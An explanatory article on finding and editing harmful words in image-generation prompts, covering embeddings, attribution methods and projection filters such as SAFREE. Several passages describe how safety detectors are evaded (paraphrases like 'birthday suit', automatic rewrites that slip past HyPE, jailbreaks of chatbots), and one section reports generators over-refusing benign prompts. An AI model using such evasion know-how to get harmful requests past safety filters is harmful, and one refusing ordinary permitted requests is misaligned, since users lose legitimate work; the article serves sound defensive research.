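# Finding and editing the harmful words in an image-generation prompt: safety against faithfulness to the request

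## How does a prompt become a picture, and where can harmful meaning be caught?

A text-to-image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Illustrators, advertisers and teachers use these programs, but other people use them to make pornography, gore and hateful images. Companies that run generators try to prevent this, most simply by refusing any prompt that looks dangerous. But a single prompt often asks for both harmful and harmless things, and refusing it blocks both. Some researchers have instead tried to find the words that carry the harm and change only those. They want the picture to be safe, meaning that it leaves out the harmful content, and faithful, meaning that it includes everything else the user asked for.

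*PurifyGen* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the prompt "a man gets killed". Only "killed" has anything to do with murder, so a good edit would keep the man and remove the killing. But the prompt doesn't specify what the man should be doing instead, so even in this four-word prompt the editor has to invent something.

### From words to numbers

A generator first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words usually stay whole, while rarer ones break up. For example, "pelican" becomes "pe", "lic" and "an" (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025, *Follow the Flow*). *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one widely used tokeniser splits about 32% of the words in a large set of picture captions.

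The prompt "A man gets killed" becomes four tokens. Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022 that much of this research still uses, adds a start marker before them and an end marker after them, then pads the sequence to 77 positions. A neural network called the text encoder turns each position into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a table of 77 rows and 768 columns. The rest of the generator receives only this table, not the words themselves.

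### From noise to picture

The picture starts as random noise in a compressed form called a latent. A second network, the denoiser, estimates the noise in the latent, and the program removes some of it. The program repeats this step, typically a few dozen times, until the latent is clean. A decoder then expands the latent into pixels.

The prompt influences every step through cross-attention, in which each region of the unfinished picture takes its own weighted mixture of the 77 embeddings. The region where a face is forming, for example, can draw heavily on "man". Classifier-free guidance strengthens this use of the text, which is known as conditioning. The denoiser makes one noise estimate with the prompt, ε(p), and one with an empty prompt, ε(∅). The program then uses ε(∅) + γ(ε(p) − ε(∅)), where the guidance scale γ is typically 7.5, which pushes the picture further towards the prompt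 than ε(p) alone would.

Many newer generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction from noise to picture instead of the noise itself. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPSD-Erase* that diffusion and flow-matching models both start from noise and repeatedly apply a learned update. Most of what follows therefore applies to both, though their text encoders differ in important ways.

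### A position in the embedding is not a word

Text encoders produce contextual embeddings, so each token's row also holds information from other tokens. An editor therefore can't rely on removing the killing from a prompt by blanking only the row for "killed", because other rows may hold it too.

The encoder mixes information between positions in its self-attention layers. For every position, a layer computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It scores the query at one position against the keys at the others, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and updates the position with the weighted sum of the values. CLIP, the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, also uses a causal mask. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (Chen, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) explains that this mask sets the score to minus infinity for every later position, so each embedding can draw only on its own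 token and those before it. In "a cat and a dog", the embedding for "dog" therefore contains some information from "cat", but not the other way round.

In "a man gets killed", the word "killed" comes last, so the rows for "a", "man" and "gets" contain none of its meaning. But the 72 rows of end marker and padding that follow can each hold the meaning of the whole sentence.

Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024), in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, showed the effect with the prompt "a man without glasses", for which Stable Diffusion tends to draw a man with glasses. The glasses stayed when they set only the row for "glasses" to zero, and also when they zeroed only the end-marker rows. Zeroing both removed the glasses but often changed other parts of the picture.

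That demonstration rests on a few example pictures, but Chen and colleagues report rates. They took 400 prompts that each named two animals and masked the embeddings of all five words, leaving only the start marker, end marker and padding. Only 4% of the pictures contained neither animal, compared with 1.5% when nothing was masked. The remaining embeddings preserved the general subject better than the details, since the share of pictures showing both animals as separate creatures fell from about 12% to 3%.

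Kaplan and colleagues encoded a full prompt, kept the rows for a chosen token, replaced the others with padding, and looked at what the generator drew. With SDXL-Turbo, which also uses CLIP, the end marker alone produced a picture that matched the prompt 62% of the time, compared with 73% for the complete prompt. For 55% of the words and fixed phrases they tested in that model, no single token was enough to produce the thing the word or phrase named.

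Later generators use other encoders. Spingarn and colleagues trace the move from CLIP to T5, a language model from Google, and then to large language models such as Qwen in the generator FLUX.2. T5 has no causal mask, so in principle its row for "man" could contain some of the meaning of "killed". In practice, each row mostly holds the meaning of its own word. Kaplan and colleagues tested 15,950 pairs of items with FLUX.1 schnell, which relies mainly on T5, and found information flowing from one item to the other in about 11% of them. The row for "dog" in "a green dog" holds no visible green, but the row for "pool" in "a pool by a table" produces a pool table on its own.

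To test how much the picture-making half of the system needs this context, Spingarn and colleagues replaced each word's embedding with an average taken over unrelated sentences in which the same word stood at the same position. A judging model then compared the resulting pictures with those from the normal embeddings. In newer generators built on transformers (Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2), it rated the pictures from averaged embeddings no worse at least 65% of the time for most combinations of generator and test set. Pictures from the normal embeddings scored 70 to 90% on the same measure. With two older models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, the averaged embeddings scored only 0.2% and 4%.

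Newer generators can work out how the words in a prompt relate without context from the encoder, but that context still affects them when it is present. On 110 prompts that Kaplan and colleagues chose because a neighbouring word misleads the generator, FLUX.1 schnell drew the wrong sense 94% of the time. Replacing the misread word's rows in the embedding with rows encoded from a short, clean phrase cut that to 14%. An editor who wants to change "killed" in the embedding has to know which encoder produced the embedding and where else the word's meaning is encoded.

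### What counts as harmful

Most of the research uses seven categories from I2P, a test set introduced in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022). The paper lists the search terms used to collect the prompts from Lexica, a website of generated images. The categories, with some of their search terms in parentheses, are hate; harassment ("bullying", "threatening"); violence ("suffering", "humiliation"); self-harm ("suicide", "eating disorder"); sexual content ("nudity"); shocking content ("bodily fluids", "obscene gestures"); and illegal activity ("theft", "drug use"). The boundaries between categories are imprecise, and "humiliation", for example, could as easily count as harassment.

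Other researchers categorize harm differently. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) use nine categories, including privacy, copyright and discrimination, and acknowledge that no universal definition of a harmful prompt exists. A sensitive word does not by itself make a prompt harmful. Qi and colleagues, for example, count a request for bridesmaid dresses in "nude tones" as benign.

### Four places to intervene

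A provider can block the prompt, edit it, alter the generator, or check the finished picture.

Blocking comes first in the pipeline and takes the least computing. A classifier scores the text, and the service refuses the prompt if the score is too high. These classifiers handle paraphrase poorly. *Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "a person in a birthday suit", which requests nudity without any word a blocklist would contain. Classifiers also block harmless requests. One of Cheng and colleagues' benign prompts is for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game Minecraft. DALL-E 3 and FLUX1.1-Pro refused it, while Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated an image.

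Cheng and colleagues tested how often image generators refuse benign prompts with alarming wording, using 1,800 such prompts. DALL-E 3 refused 88% of those about individual privacy through ChatGPT, but 7.5% through the API. Across models and categories, safer behaviour on harmful prompts went with more refusals of benign ones (rank correlation 0.898). The researchers kept prompts that another model had tended to reject, so the refusal rates are higher than they would be in everyday use, but this selection less easily explains the correlation.

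A system can also check the picture after generating it. The checker that ships with Stable Diffusion compares an embedding of the finished image with embeddings of 17 explicit concepts and substitutes a black square if any match is too close. It can catch harm that it recognises however the user worded the request, but the user still loses the whole picture.

Altering the generator means retraining it or rewriting some of its weights so that it can no longer draw the banned concept. A milder method, used in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, leaves the weights unchanged and steers each denoising step away from the concept. The usual complaint is that other pictures get worse too. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, removing everyday objects so that they could measure the damage. Of the pictures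 that should have been unaffected, about 92% showed the right thing before erasure and 53 to 67% did afterwards, depending on the method. The damage was worst for the concepts closest to the erased one, so that erasing "red car", for example, also harmed pictures of red buses.

Newer work partly answers this complaint. Zheng and colleagues tried to remove all seven I2P categories from Z-Image, a recent flow-matching model. Their adaptation of an older method cut the share of flagged pictures from 12.2% to 1.3%, but the model's score on GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their prompts, fell from 61 to 14. Their own method left 4.1% of pictures flagged, with a score of 55. The older method might have done better if its inventors had adapted it themselves, but the new method's six-point drop is still far smaller than the losses Saha and colleagues reported.

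Changes to a model's weights also have an advantage over any prompt editor because they are part of the model itself. Anyone who downloads an open model can delete the filters around it, as Zheng and colleagues stress. Prompt editing therefore makes sense mainly where a company runs the generator on its own machines.

Editing a prompt is appealing because it could keep the harmless part of a mixed request and leave the generator unchanged for everyone else. A text edit deletes, swaps or rewrites words, while an embedding edit keeps the wording and changes the numbers that the encoder produces from it. Qiu and colleagues prefer to edit the embedding because it guides the picture directly and because synonyms such as "nude" and "naked" have similar embeddings, so a method that has learned one may also handle the other. Both kinds of edit need a way to identify which words to change, whether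 by scoring single words or by using the geometry of the embeddings. Whether a service should edit a given prompt or refuse it is a question of policy as well as technique.

### Projection, in two dimensions

An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers that can be drawn as an arrow from the origin. The geometry is the same as in school, but with more axes. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the horizontal axis pointed in the direction of "violence". With invented values, "killed" could be the arrow (4, 3) and "man" the arrow (0.5, 3).

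A perpendicular dropped from the tip of the "killed" arrow meets the violence axis at (4, 0). This is the arrow's projection, the part that lies along the banned direction. The remainder, (0, 3), is perpendicular to that direction and is called the residual. The two parts add up to the original arrow, and by Pythagoras their squared lengths add up to its squared length (16 + 9 = 25). The projection of "killed" is 80% as long as the arrow itself, compared with about 16% for "man". A test for risky words can use these proportions, and an edit can discard the projection and keep the residual.

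One direction seldom covers a whole idea, so researchers take the embeddings of several words or phrases, such as "murder", "blood" and "assault". The set of all linear combinations of these embeddings is called the concept subspace. Two embeddings that point in different directions span a plane, and *k* of them span at most *k* dimensions of the 768. If the columns of a matrix *C* are these embeddings, and none is a combination of the others, the projection of a vector *v* onto the subspace is *Pv*, with *P* = *C*(*C*ᵀ*C*)⁻¹*C*ᵀ, and the residual is *v* − *Pv*. *Pv* is the point in the subspace nearest to *v*. SAFREE, a filter that needs no training, builds on this projection.

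Cao and colleagues describe their edit as a projection into the "null space" of the matrix of toxic concepts, *C*. Strictly, the vectors at right angles to every toxic embedding form the null space of the transpose, *C*ᵀ. The null space they define contains lists of *k* weights, not embeddings. The intended operation is still the one described above.

The drawing makes the method look more selective than it is, because its horizontal axis represents only violence. A subspace built from real words contains whatever those words have in common, which for "murder", "blood" and "assault" presumably includes drama, human bodies and being English nouns. Discarding the projection also discards some of these shared features, possibly including part of what the prompt conveys about the man's body.

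## How can a system tell which words a safety classifier reacts to?

A service may need to change only the harmful part of a prompt, but its classifier often scores the prompt as a whole. The classifier might rate "a man gets killed" as 95% likely to be harmful without identifying "killed" as the reason. Attribution gives each token a score for how much it contributed to the classifier's decision. An editor can then rank the tokens and change the highest-scoring ones.

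Researchers have scored each token's effect on the classifier by removing tokens one at a time, by measuring how sensitive the classifier is to each token, and by adding up that sensitivity along a path from a neutral input to the prompt. They have also trained networks to produce the scores directly.

### Removing one token at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out, which Qi and colleagues use in SafeGuider. Their system is built around a small classifier, the recogniser, that takes only the embedding of the end marker. The end marker works for this because it can draw on every word in the prompt. The recogniser is a three-layer network that turns the embedding's 768 numbers into a safety score *S* between 0 and 1. A high score means the prompt is safe, and a prompt that scores 0.5 or less goes to the editor.

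To score the tokens, SafeGuider deletes one token from the prompt, encodes what is left, and runs the recogniser again. It does this for each token in turn. The score for token *i* is the change

Δᵢ = *S*(prompt without token *i*) − *S*(prompt).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "a man gets killed" has a safety score of 0.05. Removing "killed" raises the score to 0.90, while removing "man" raises it only to 0.07. Each token's score is the increase, 0.85 for "killed" and 0.02 for "man", so "killed" ranks first. SafeGuider uses this ranking to begin a search for the best set of tokens to remove.

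Leave-one-out treats the classifier as a black box, so it works with any classifier that returns a number, including a commercial one available only through an API. It also handles the mixing of information between positions well, because deleting "killed" before encoding removes its traces from the end marker and the padding as well as from its own row.

Ranking the tokens requires one run of the encoder and recogniser for the full prompt and one more for each token. CLIP accepts up to 75 tokens between its start and end markers, so the ranking takes at most 76 runs. In Qi and colleagues' tests, SafeGuider added about 12 seconds to an image generation that took 65. Most of the added time probably went on the search, which keeps six candidate prompts and can continue for 25 rounds.

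Leave-one-out can also miss words that have the same meaning. If a prompt says "a nude, naked man", deleting either adjective leaves the other, so the classifier's score may hardly change, which makes both words look unimportant.

### Measuring sensitivity with gradients

A gradient shows how a classifier's output would change if its input changed slightly. If a token's embedding has 768 numbers, its gradient also has 768, each giving the rate at which the output changes as the matching number in the embedding changes. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes the gradients for all tokens in one backward pass.

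Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use gradients in PromptSan-Modify, a method from their paper *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*. They trained a separate classifier for each category of harm, such as nudity or violence, on ViSU, a dataset that pairs safe and unsafe prompts of similar meaning. Each classifier is small, with about 1.1 million parameters, and returns a probability *C* that the prompt is harmful.

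PromptSan-Modify first turns this probability into a loss,

*L* = −log(1 − *C*),

which is close to zero for a prompt that looks safe and grows without limit as *C* approaches 1. It then computes the gradient of *L* at each token's embedding **e**ᵢ and takes the largest component, ignoring signs:

*g*ᵢ = maxₖ |∂*L*/∂*e*ᵢₖ|.

If embeddings had only three numbers and the gradient at "killed" were (0.1, −0.7, 0.2), the score for "killed" would be 0.7. The method then adjusts only the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens.

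Xie and colleagues use the top-*p* rule from text generation to decide how many tokens count as high-scoring. In its usual form, the rule selects tokens from the highest score down until their combined share of the total reaches *p*. Xie and colleagues set *p* to 0.1. They suggest that a low threshold worked best in their tests because most harmful prompts contain only a few problematic words. At this threshold, the usual rule selects only the top token in a prompt of ten tokens or fewer, because that token always has at least a tenth of the total.

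A score that ignores sign can flag words that make a prompt look safer. In "a man with a toy gun", the word "toy" might have this effect, and the classifier could be very sensitive to it for that reason. A gradient-size score would then rank "toy" among the suspected harmful words. Leave-one-out would give it a negative score, since deleting it makes the prompt look more dangerous.

The result also depends on where in the model the system measures the gradient. Xie and colleagues define the token embeddings as outputs of the text encoder, with one row per token, but their classifier takes a single list of 768 numbers, so some step has to condense the rows into one. If that step kept only the end marker's row, the gradient at every other output row would be exactly zero, even though the words had already influenced the end marker inside the encoder.

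Chatbot designers have used gradient size against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into answering a request it should refuse. *Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) measures how likely the chatbot is to comply, so it needs no separate classifier. Its loss is −log *P*(*y* | prompt), where *y* is the reply "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." Each token's score is the length of its gradient vector, and the system shrinks the embeddings of the highest-scoring quarter of tokens to 30% or 50% of their size, depending on the chatbot. Hu and colleagues report that this protected two chatbots, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, against various attacks while they still answered ordinary questions competently. But the method also highlights a quarter of the tokens in harmless prompts. When Hu and colleagues increased that share, attacks succeeded less often, but answers to ordinary questions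 got worse. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reuses the score to find false answers that attackers have planted in documents a chatbot looks up. *SafePTR* (2025), a related defence for chatbots that accept images, removes harmful tokens partway through the model. Removing them in only two to four neighbouring layers cut the attack success rate from 67.3% to 4.2%.

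### When the gradient is zero

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so it can miss a word that matters a lot, a problem known as saturation. Suppose a classifier's output is *f*(*x*) = min(1, *x*), which can't go above 1, and *x* is the amount of violence in the prompt. At *x* = 2 the output is 1, and changing *x* slightly doesn't affect it. The gradient is therefore 0, even though removing all the violence would reduce the output to 0.

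Many real classifiers also flatten out because they end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number *z* into a probability *C*. The slope of this curve is *C*(1 − *C*), so at *C* = 0.99 it is about 0.01. The loss in PromptSan-Modify corrects for this, because the slope of −log(1 − *C*) with respect to *z* is *C*, or 0.99. Even without this correction, a flat final curve shrinks the gradients of all tokens by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. Saturation inside the network is more serious because it can hide some tokens and not others.

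Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, addresses saturation by looking at more than one point. It starts from a baseline *x*′, an input meant to carry no information, and moves in a straight line to the real input *x*. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. For one number *x*ⱼ in the input, the formula is

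IGⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ (*x*′ + *a*(*x* − *x*′)) d*a*.

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the rise in output from the baseline to the real input. In general, the scores of all the inputs add up to this change in output, *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′).

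Integrated gradients also handle redundant words, such as "nude" and "naked" in the same prompt. Let *f* = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂), where the inputs represent the two words and both equal 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, so leave-one-out gives both words a score of 0, and the plain gradients are also 0. Integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) give each word a score of ½.

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at *m* points along the path, which requires *m* forward and *m* backward passes. In the one-input example, the gradients at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so four points are enough to give the right average. A large network usually needs more, and 50 is a common choice.

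The choice of baseline can change the score. If the path in the example began at 1 instead of 0, it would lie entirely on the flat part of the function and the score would be 0. For text, the input that carries no information is less obvious. Common choices are all-zero embeddings and the embedding of the padding token.

### From gradients to words

*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) applies integrated gradients to prompts in a system called HyPS, which then deletes or replaces the words it finds. HyPS uses a variant called Layer Integrated Gradients, which attributes the output to a chosen layer of the network. The researchers chose the first layer, where each embedding still belongs to a single token because self-attention hasn't yet mixed in its neighbours. Gradients pass back through the whole encoder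 to reach this layer, so if the meaning of "killed" influenced the classifier through the end marker, the method still attributes that influence to "killed".

HyPS gives each token a single score that covers all the numbers in its embedding. It then adds the scores of the tokens in each word, so "pelican" would get the sum of the scores for "pe", "lic" and "an". Adding suits integrated gradients because the word scores then have the same total as the token scores. The paper doesn't state which baseline the system uses, so another team would have to guess it to reproduce the scores.

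### HyPE, the detector behind HyPS

The scores in HyPS explain the decisions of a detector called HyPE. Unlike the other classifiers, HyPE learns where harmless prompts usually lie in an embedding space and flags any prompt that falls too far outside that region.

The space is hyperbolic, meaning that it curves in such a way that the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This makes it a good fit for tree-like data, in which a few general ideas branch into many specific ones. A text encoder called HySAC gives each prompt a position. In the version of hyperbolic geometry that HyPE uses, a position is a list of numbers (*x*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) that satisfies

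−*x*₀² + *x*₁² + … + *x*ₙ² = −1/*K*,

where *K* is a positive constant that sets the curvature. The centre is the point (1/√*K*, 0, …, 0). The distance *d* from the centre to a prompt depends only on the first number in the prompt's list:

*d* = (1/√*K*) arccosh(√*K* *x*₀).

HyPE flags the prompt if its distance *d* is greater than a radius *R*, regardless of the prompt's direction.

The radius is the only number that HyPE learns. Given *n* harmless training prompts at distances *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, training looks for the *R* that minimises

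½*R*² + (1/*n*ν) Σ max(0, *d*ᵢ − *R*).

The first term penalises a large radius, and the second adds a penalty for every harmless prompt left outside it. Setting the derivative to zero shows that, at the best radius, the share of training prompts left outside equals ν*R*. A larger ν therefore gives a smaller radius and more false alarms. Maljkovic and colleagues describe ν the other way round in one passage, but their formula and tests are consistent with this reading. They set ν to 0.0325.

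Maljkovic and colleagues stress that HyPE trains only on harmless prompts. That is true of the radius, but the system as a whole also learned from harmful examples. HySAC was trained on pairs of safe and unsafe images and captions, and the researchers chose the value of ν that best separated safe from harmful prompts in a validation set.

Most of the reported results are F1 scores, which combine precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags. HyPE scored 0.98 on test prompts from ViSU, the dataset that also supplied its training prompts. It scored 0.95 on MMA-Diffusion and 0.78 on SneakyPrompt, two collections of prompts that other researchers built to attack image generators. It also let through 99% of harmless captions from COCO, a large set of everyday photographs.

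HyPE did much worse on I2P, the test set that the seven categories of harm come from. Maljkovic and colleagues selected 340 of its sexual and violent prompts, and HyPE flagged 66% of them. The best of the five rival detectors flagged 65%. HyPS looks for harmful words only after HyPE has flagged a prompt, so the third of these prompts that HyPE missed would have gone to the generator unedited. One prompt in the set asks for a photo of Donald Trump with a gun at a protest, which is hard to recognise as harmful from its wording.

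It is hard to tell how much of HyPE's success comes from its hyperbolic geometry. Maljkovic and colleagues built the same kind of detector on ordinary CLIP embeddings and report an F1 score of 0.66 on ViSU, compared with 0.98 for HyPE. But they also report a precision of 0.08 and a recall of 0.96 for the CLIP detector, which would give an F1 score of about 0.15, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong. The two encoders were also trained differently, and HyPE's encoder, HySAC, was trained specifically for safety.

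An attacker who knows the encoder and the radius can get past HyPE. Maljkovic and colleagues automatically rewrote harmful prompts to stay inside the radius, and HyPE's recall fell from 0.99 to 0.12 as they gave evasion more weight. The rewritten prompts also lost much of their harmful meaning, so the drop in recall makes the attack look more dangerous than it is.

HyPE outputs yes or no, and the gradient of that output is zero everywhere except at the boundary, so integrated gradients must work on the underlying distance *d*. HyPS therefore gives a word a high score if it moves the prompt far from the centre, and an unusual but harmless word could do that too.

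### Training a network to give the scores

Embedding Sanitizer, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2024, scores each token directly instead of explaining a separate classifier. Its two networks sit between the text encoder and the image generator. E-Net, a six-layer transformer, takes the encoder's output and produces a "toxic embedding" **t**ᵢ for each token, which estimates the harmful content in that token's row of the output. The two-layer S-Net turns each toxic embedding into a score *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1. The system then subtracts a multiple of *s*ᵢ**t**ᵢ from the original row.

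Qiu and colleagues trained their networks without labelling individual words in the prompts as harmful or harmless. They chose seven pairs of words, one for each I2P category, such as "nude" and "dressed", "violent" and "peaceful", and "illegal" and "legal". They generated prompts by stringing random tokens together and inserting some of the harmful words, then made a second version of each prompt with the harmless partners in their place. The networks learned to make the edited embeddings of the two versions match, and were also penalised for changing ordinary COCO captions. Training on 320,000 synthetic prompts took about an hour on one graphics card.

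A word's score depends on its context. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, "suit" scores 0.64 in "birthday suit" but 0.05 in "formal suit". The system also detects some words that weren't in the seven pairs, giving "naked" 0.90 and "topless" 0.44. This depended on having the networks clean both versions of a training prompt before comparing them, because a random prompt can contain a harmful word that isn't on the list, and that word then appears in the supposedly harmless version too. Without this step, the score for "topless" fell to 0.03.

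Harmless words can also get high scores. "Person" scores 0.62 next to "nude", which Qiu and colleagues attribute to the encoder mixing the meaning of "nude" into the row for "person". That high score may be right for an embedding edit, since the row does contain something to remove, but it would be misleading for a text edit because the word "person" isn't the problem.

These scores aren't probabilities of harm, because the training compares only finished embeddings, which depend on the product of *s*ᵢ and **t**ᵢ. If the networks doubled every toxic embedding and halved every score, the edited embeddings would be the same. A score of 0.62 therefore has no fixed meaning, and a provider that wanted to use the scores to choose which words of the prompt to edit would have to find a threshold by experiment.

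A simpler method is to ask a large language model which words are harmful. *DELMAN* (2025), a defence for chatbots, has GPT-4 list the most harmful words or phrases in a query. This requires no gradients or training, but the list has no scores, and because GPT-4 chooses the words, it doesn't show which ones a particular classifier reacts to.

### Cost, training data and access

| Method | What a token's score measures | Work needed to score *n* tokens | What the system learned from | Access to the classifier |
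|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (Qi and colleagues) | Change in the safety score without the token | *n* + 1 forward passes | About 80% of 19,860 labelled prompts | Output only |
| Gradient size (Xie and colleagues) | Largest effect of a small change to one number | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | ViSU prompts, with one classifier per category | Internal weights |
| Integrated gradients (Maljkovic and colleagues) | Contribution to the rise from the baseline | *m* forward and *m* backward passes | Harmless prompts for the radius, safe and unsafe pairs for the encoder | Internal weights |
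| Learned scorer (Qiu and colleagues) | How strongly the system edits the token | 1 forward pass through two extra networks | Seven word pairs and harmless captions | No classifier |

Differences in speed are unlikely to determine the choice of method for image generation. Even the slower methods rerun only the text encoder and a small detector, which require far less computation than generating an image. Qiu and colleagues found that Embedding Sanitizer added almost nothing to the time per image.

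The methods differ more in how easily they can be adapted to another generator. Embedding Sanitizer works unchanged on Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5, which share a text encoder, but a generator with a different encoder would need a newly trained version. Qi and colleagues had to retrain their recogniser to use it with the T5 encoder in FLUX.1. HyPS has its own encoder and returns edited text, so in principle it can work with any generator that accepts a written prompt.

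A larger difficulty is that attribution only explains the classifier's decisions, so it can't identify the harmful words in a prompt that the classifier wrongly passes as safe. HyPE often missed harmful prompts in I2P. Qi and colleagues' recogniser missed far fewer, at 5.5% of the sexual prompts in I2P and 1.4% of the others. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Qi and colleagues used a different selection of prompts and trained on several thousand harmful prompts with similarly indirect wording.

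A classifier can also label prompts correctly by relying on harmless words. Qi and colleagues took their harmless training prompts from image captions on the web, while one of the harmful prompts they print ends with "digital illustration by ruan jia on artstation", a typical phrase in prompts for image generators. If such phrases are common in the harmful prompts and rare in the captions, the classifier could learn to treat "artstation" as a sign of harm. Their false-alarm rates, 0.7% on one set and 0.15% on another, wouldn't reveal this, because both sets consist of captions. Leave-one-out would then correctly show that the classifier depends on "artstation", and the editor would delete a harmless word.

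## How does a projection test decide that a word carries a banned idea?

A projection test compares the prompt's embeddings with the embeddings of phrases that someone has listed to describe a banned idea. It doesn't use a classifier, so it isn't subject to a classifier's mistakes. It also needs no training or labelled prompts, and banning something new only takes a new list.

That flexibility matters because people disagree about what is unsafe. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *SAFREE* that someone with post-traumatic stress disorder might find pictures of skyscrapers or the deep sea distressing. An ordinary safety classifier would ignore a skyscraper, but a user could add "skyscraper" to the list.

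Several later systems build on SAFREE. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) lists four (SafeD, SGF, STG and CASG) that extend either SAFREE or the similar steering in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, for example by adding a correction during denoising. PurifyGen and CALM, the method Park and colleagues propose, change the test itself.

### From a list of phrases to a flagged token

SAFREE first turns each banned phrase into a vector. For nudity, the phrases include "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography". These vectors are the columns of a matrix *C*, so every point in the concept subspace has the form *Cz*, where *z* holds one weight per phrase.

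At the point nearest to a vector *v*, the residual *v* − *Cz* is at right angles to every column of *C*, which gives the equation

*C*ᵀ(*v* − *Cz*) = 0.

Solving for *z* and multiplying by *C* gives *Pv*, with the same matrix *P* = *C*(*C*ᵀ*C*)⁻¹*C*ᵀ as before. The residual is then (*I* − *P*)*v*, where *I* is the identity matrix. *P* depends only on the list, so a provider can compute it once and reuse it for every prompt. (SPOT, another prompt-editing method, uses "projection" to mean moving a harmful prompt to a nearby safe one.)

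SAFREE doesn't apply *P* to single tokens when it looks for the harmful ones. It leaves out one token at a time, as SafeGuider does, but measures a distance instead of a classifier's score. For a prompt with *N* token embeddings **p**₁ to **p**_N, it averages all of them except **p**ᵢ and takes the length of that average's residual:

*d*ᵢ = ‖(*I* − *P*) **p̄**₋ᵢ‖, where **p̄**₋ᵢ = (1/(*N* − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ **p**ⱼ.

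If the rest of the prompt lies further from the banned idea once "killed" is gone, then "killed" was presumably pulling the prompt towards that idea. SAFREE flags token *i* if

*d*ᵢ > (1 + α) × (the mean of the other tokens' distances).

Yoon and colleagues set α to 0.01, so SAFREE flags a token only if its distance is more than 1% above the mean of the others. It then replaces the embeddings of the flagged tokens with projected versions and leaves the rest unchanged.

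In a simple example, a prompt has three tokens, each with a two-number embedding. The banned idea lies along the axis (1, 0), so the residual of any vector is its second number.

| Token | Average of the other two | Residual length *d* | 1.01 × mean of the other distances | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.808 | No |
| (0.2, 1) | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.808 | No |
| (1, 0.2) | (0.1, 1) | 1.0 | 0.606 | Yes |

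The rule flags only (1, 0.2), the token that lies mostly along the banned axis, which is the right answer here.

### What the distance measures

The rule gets there by an indirect route. Projection is linear, so the residual of an average equals the average of the residuals. If **r**ⱼ = (*I* − *P*)**p**ⱼ is the residual of token *j*, the distance becomes

*d*ᵢ = ‖Σⱼ≠ᵢ **r**ⱼ‖ / (*N* − 1).

The formula no longer depends on the parts of the tokens that lie inside the concept subspace. In the example, changing the token (1, 0.2) to (0, 0.2) or (50, 0.2) would leave all three distances the same. SAFREE measures how much each token adds to the rest of the prompt's meaning and flags tokens that add unusually little. It does not measure how much of the banned idea a token contains.

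This can still work if all the embeddings have about the same length, because then, by Pythagoras, a token with a long projection has a short residual. CLIP's last step normalises its output, which keeps the lengths fairly similar, so the assumption is reasonable for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

A token can add little to a prompt's distance from the banned axis without carrying the banned idea. For example, the tokens (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0) all have no component along that axis. Leaving out (0, 0) gives a distance of 1, while leaving out either of the others gives 0.5. The rule flags (0, 0) because 1 exceeds its threshold of 0.505.

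A real embedding wouldn't be all zeros, but the same thing can happen when every token has the same length. Suppose we add a third dimension, keep the banned axis at (1, 0, 0), and use the tokens (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). None of them contains any of the banned idea. Without (0, 0, 1), the average is (0, 1, 0), with a residual of length 1. Without one of the others, it is (0, 0.5, 0.5), with a residual of about 0.71. The rule flags (0, 0, 1) because it points in a different direction from the rest of the prompt, so a request for a forklift in a cathedral could lose the word "forklift".

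The published rule drops a token's row from the average without re-encoding the prompt, so any trace of "killed" in later rows stays in the average. *InGuard* (2026), a system from Alibaba, replaces each token and re-encodes the prompt, but its score then also reflects changes in the other tokens' embeddings.

### A threshold with no fixed level of harm

The rule compares each token only with the others in the same prompt, so the threshold doesn't correspond to any particular amount of harm. A prompt whose words are all equally harmful would pass unchanged. For example, if a prompt consists of three copies of (1, 0.2), every distance is 0.2 and the rule flags nothing.

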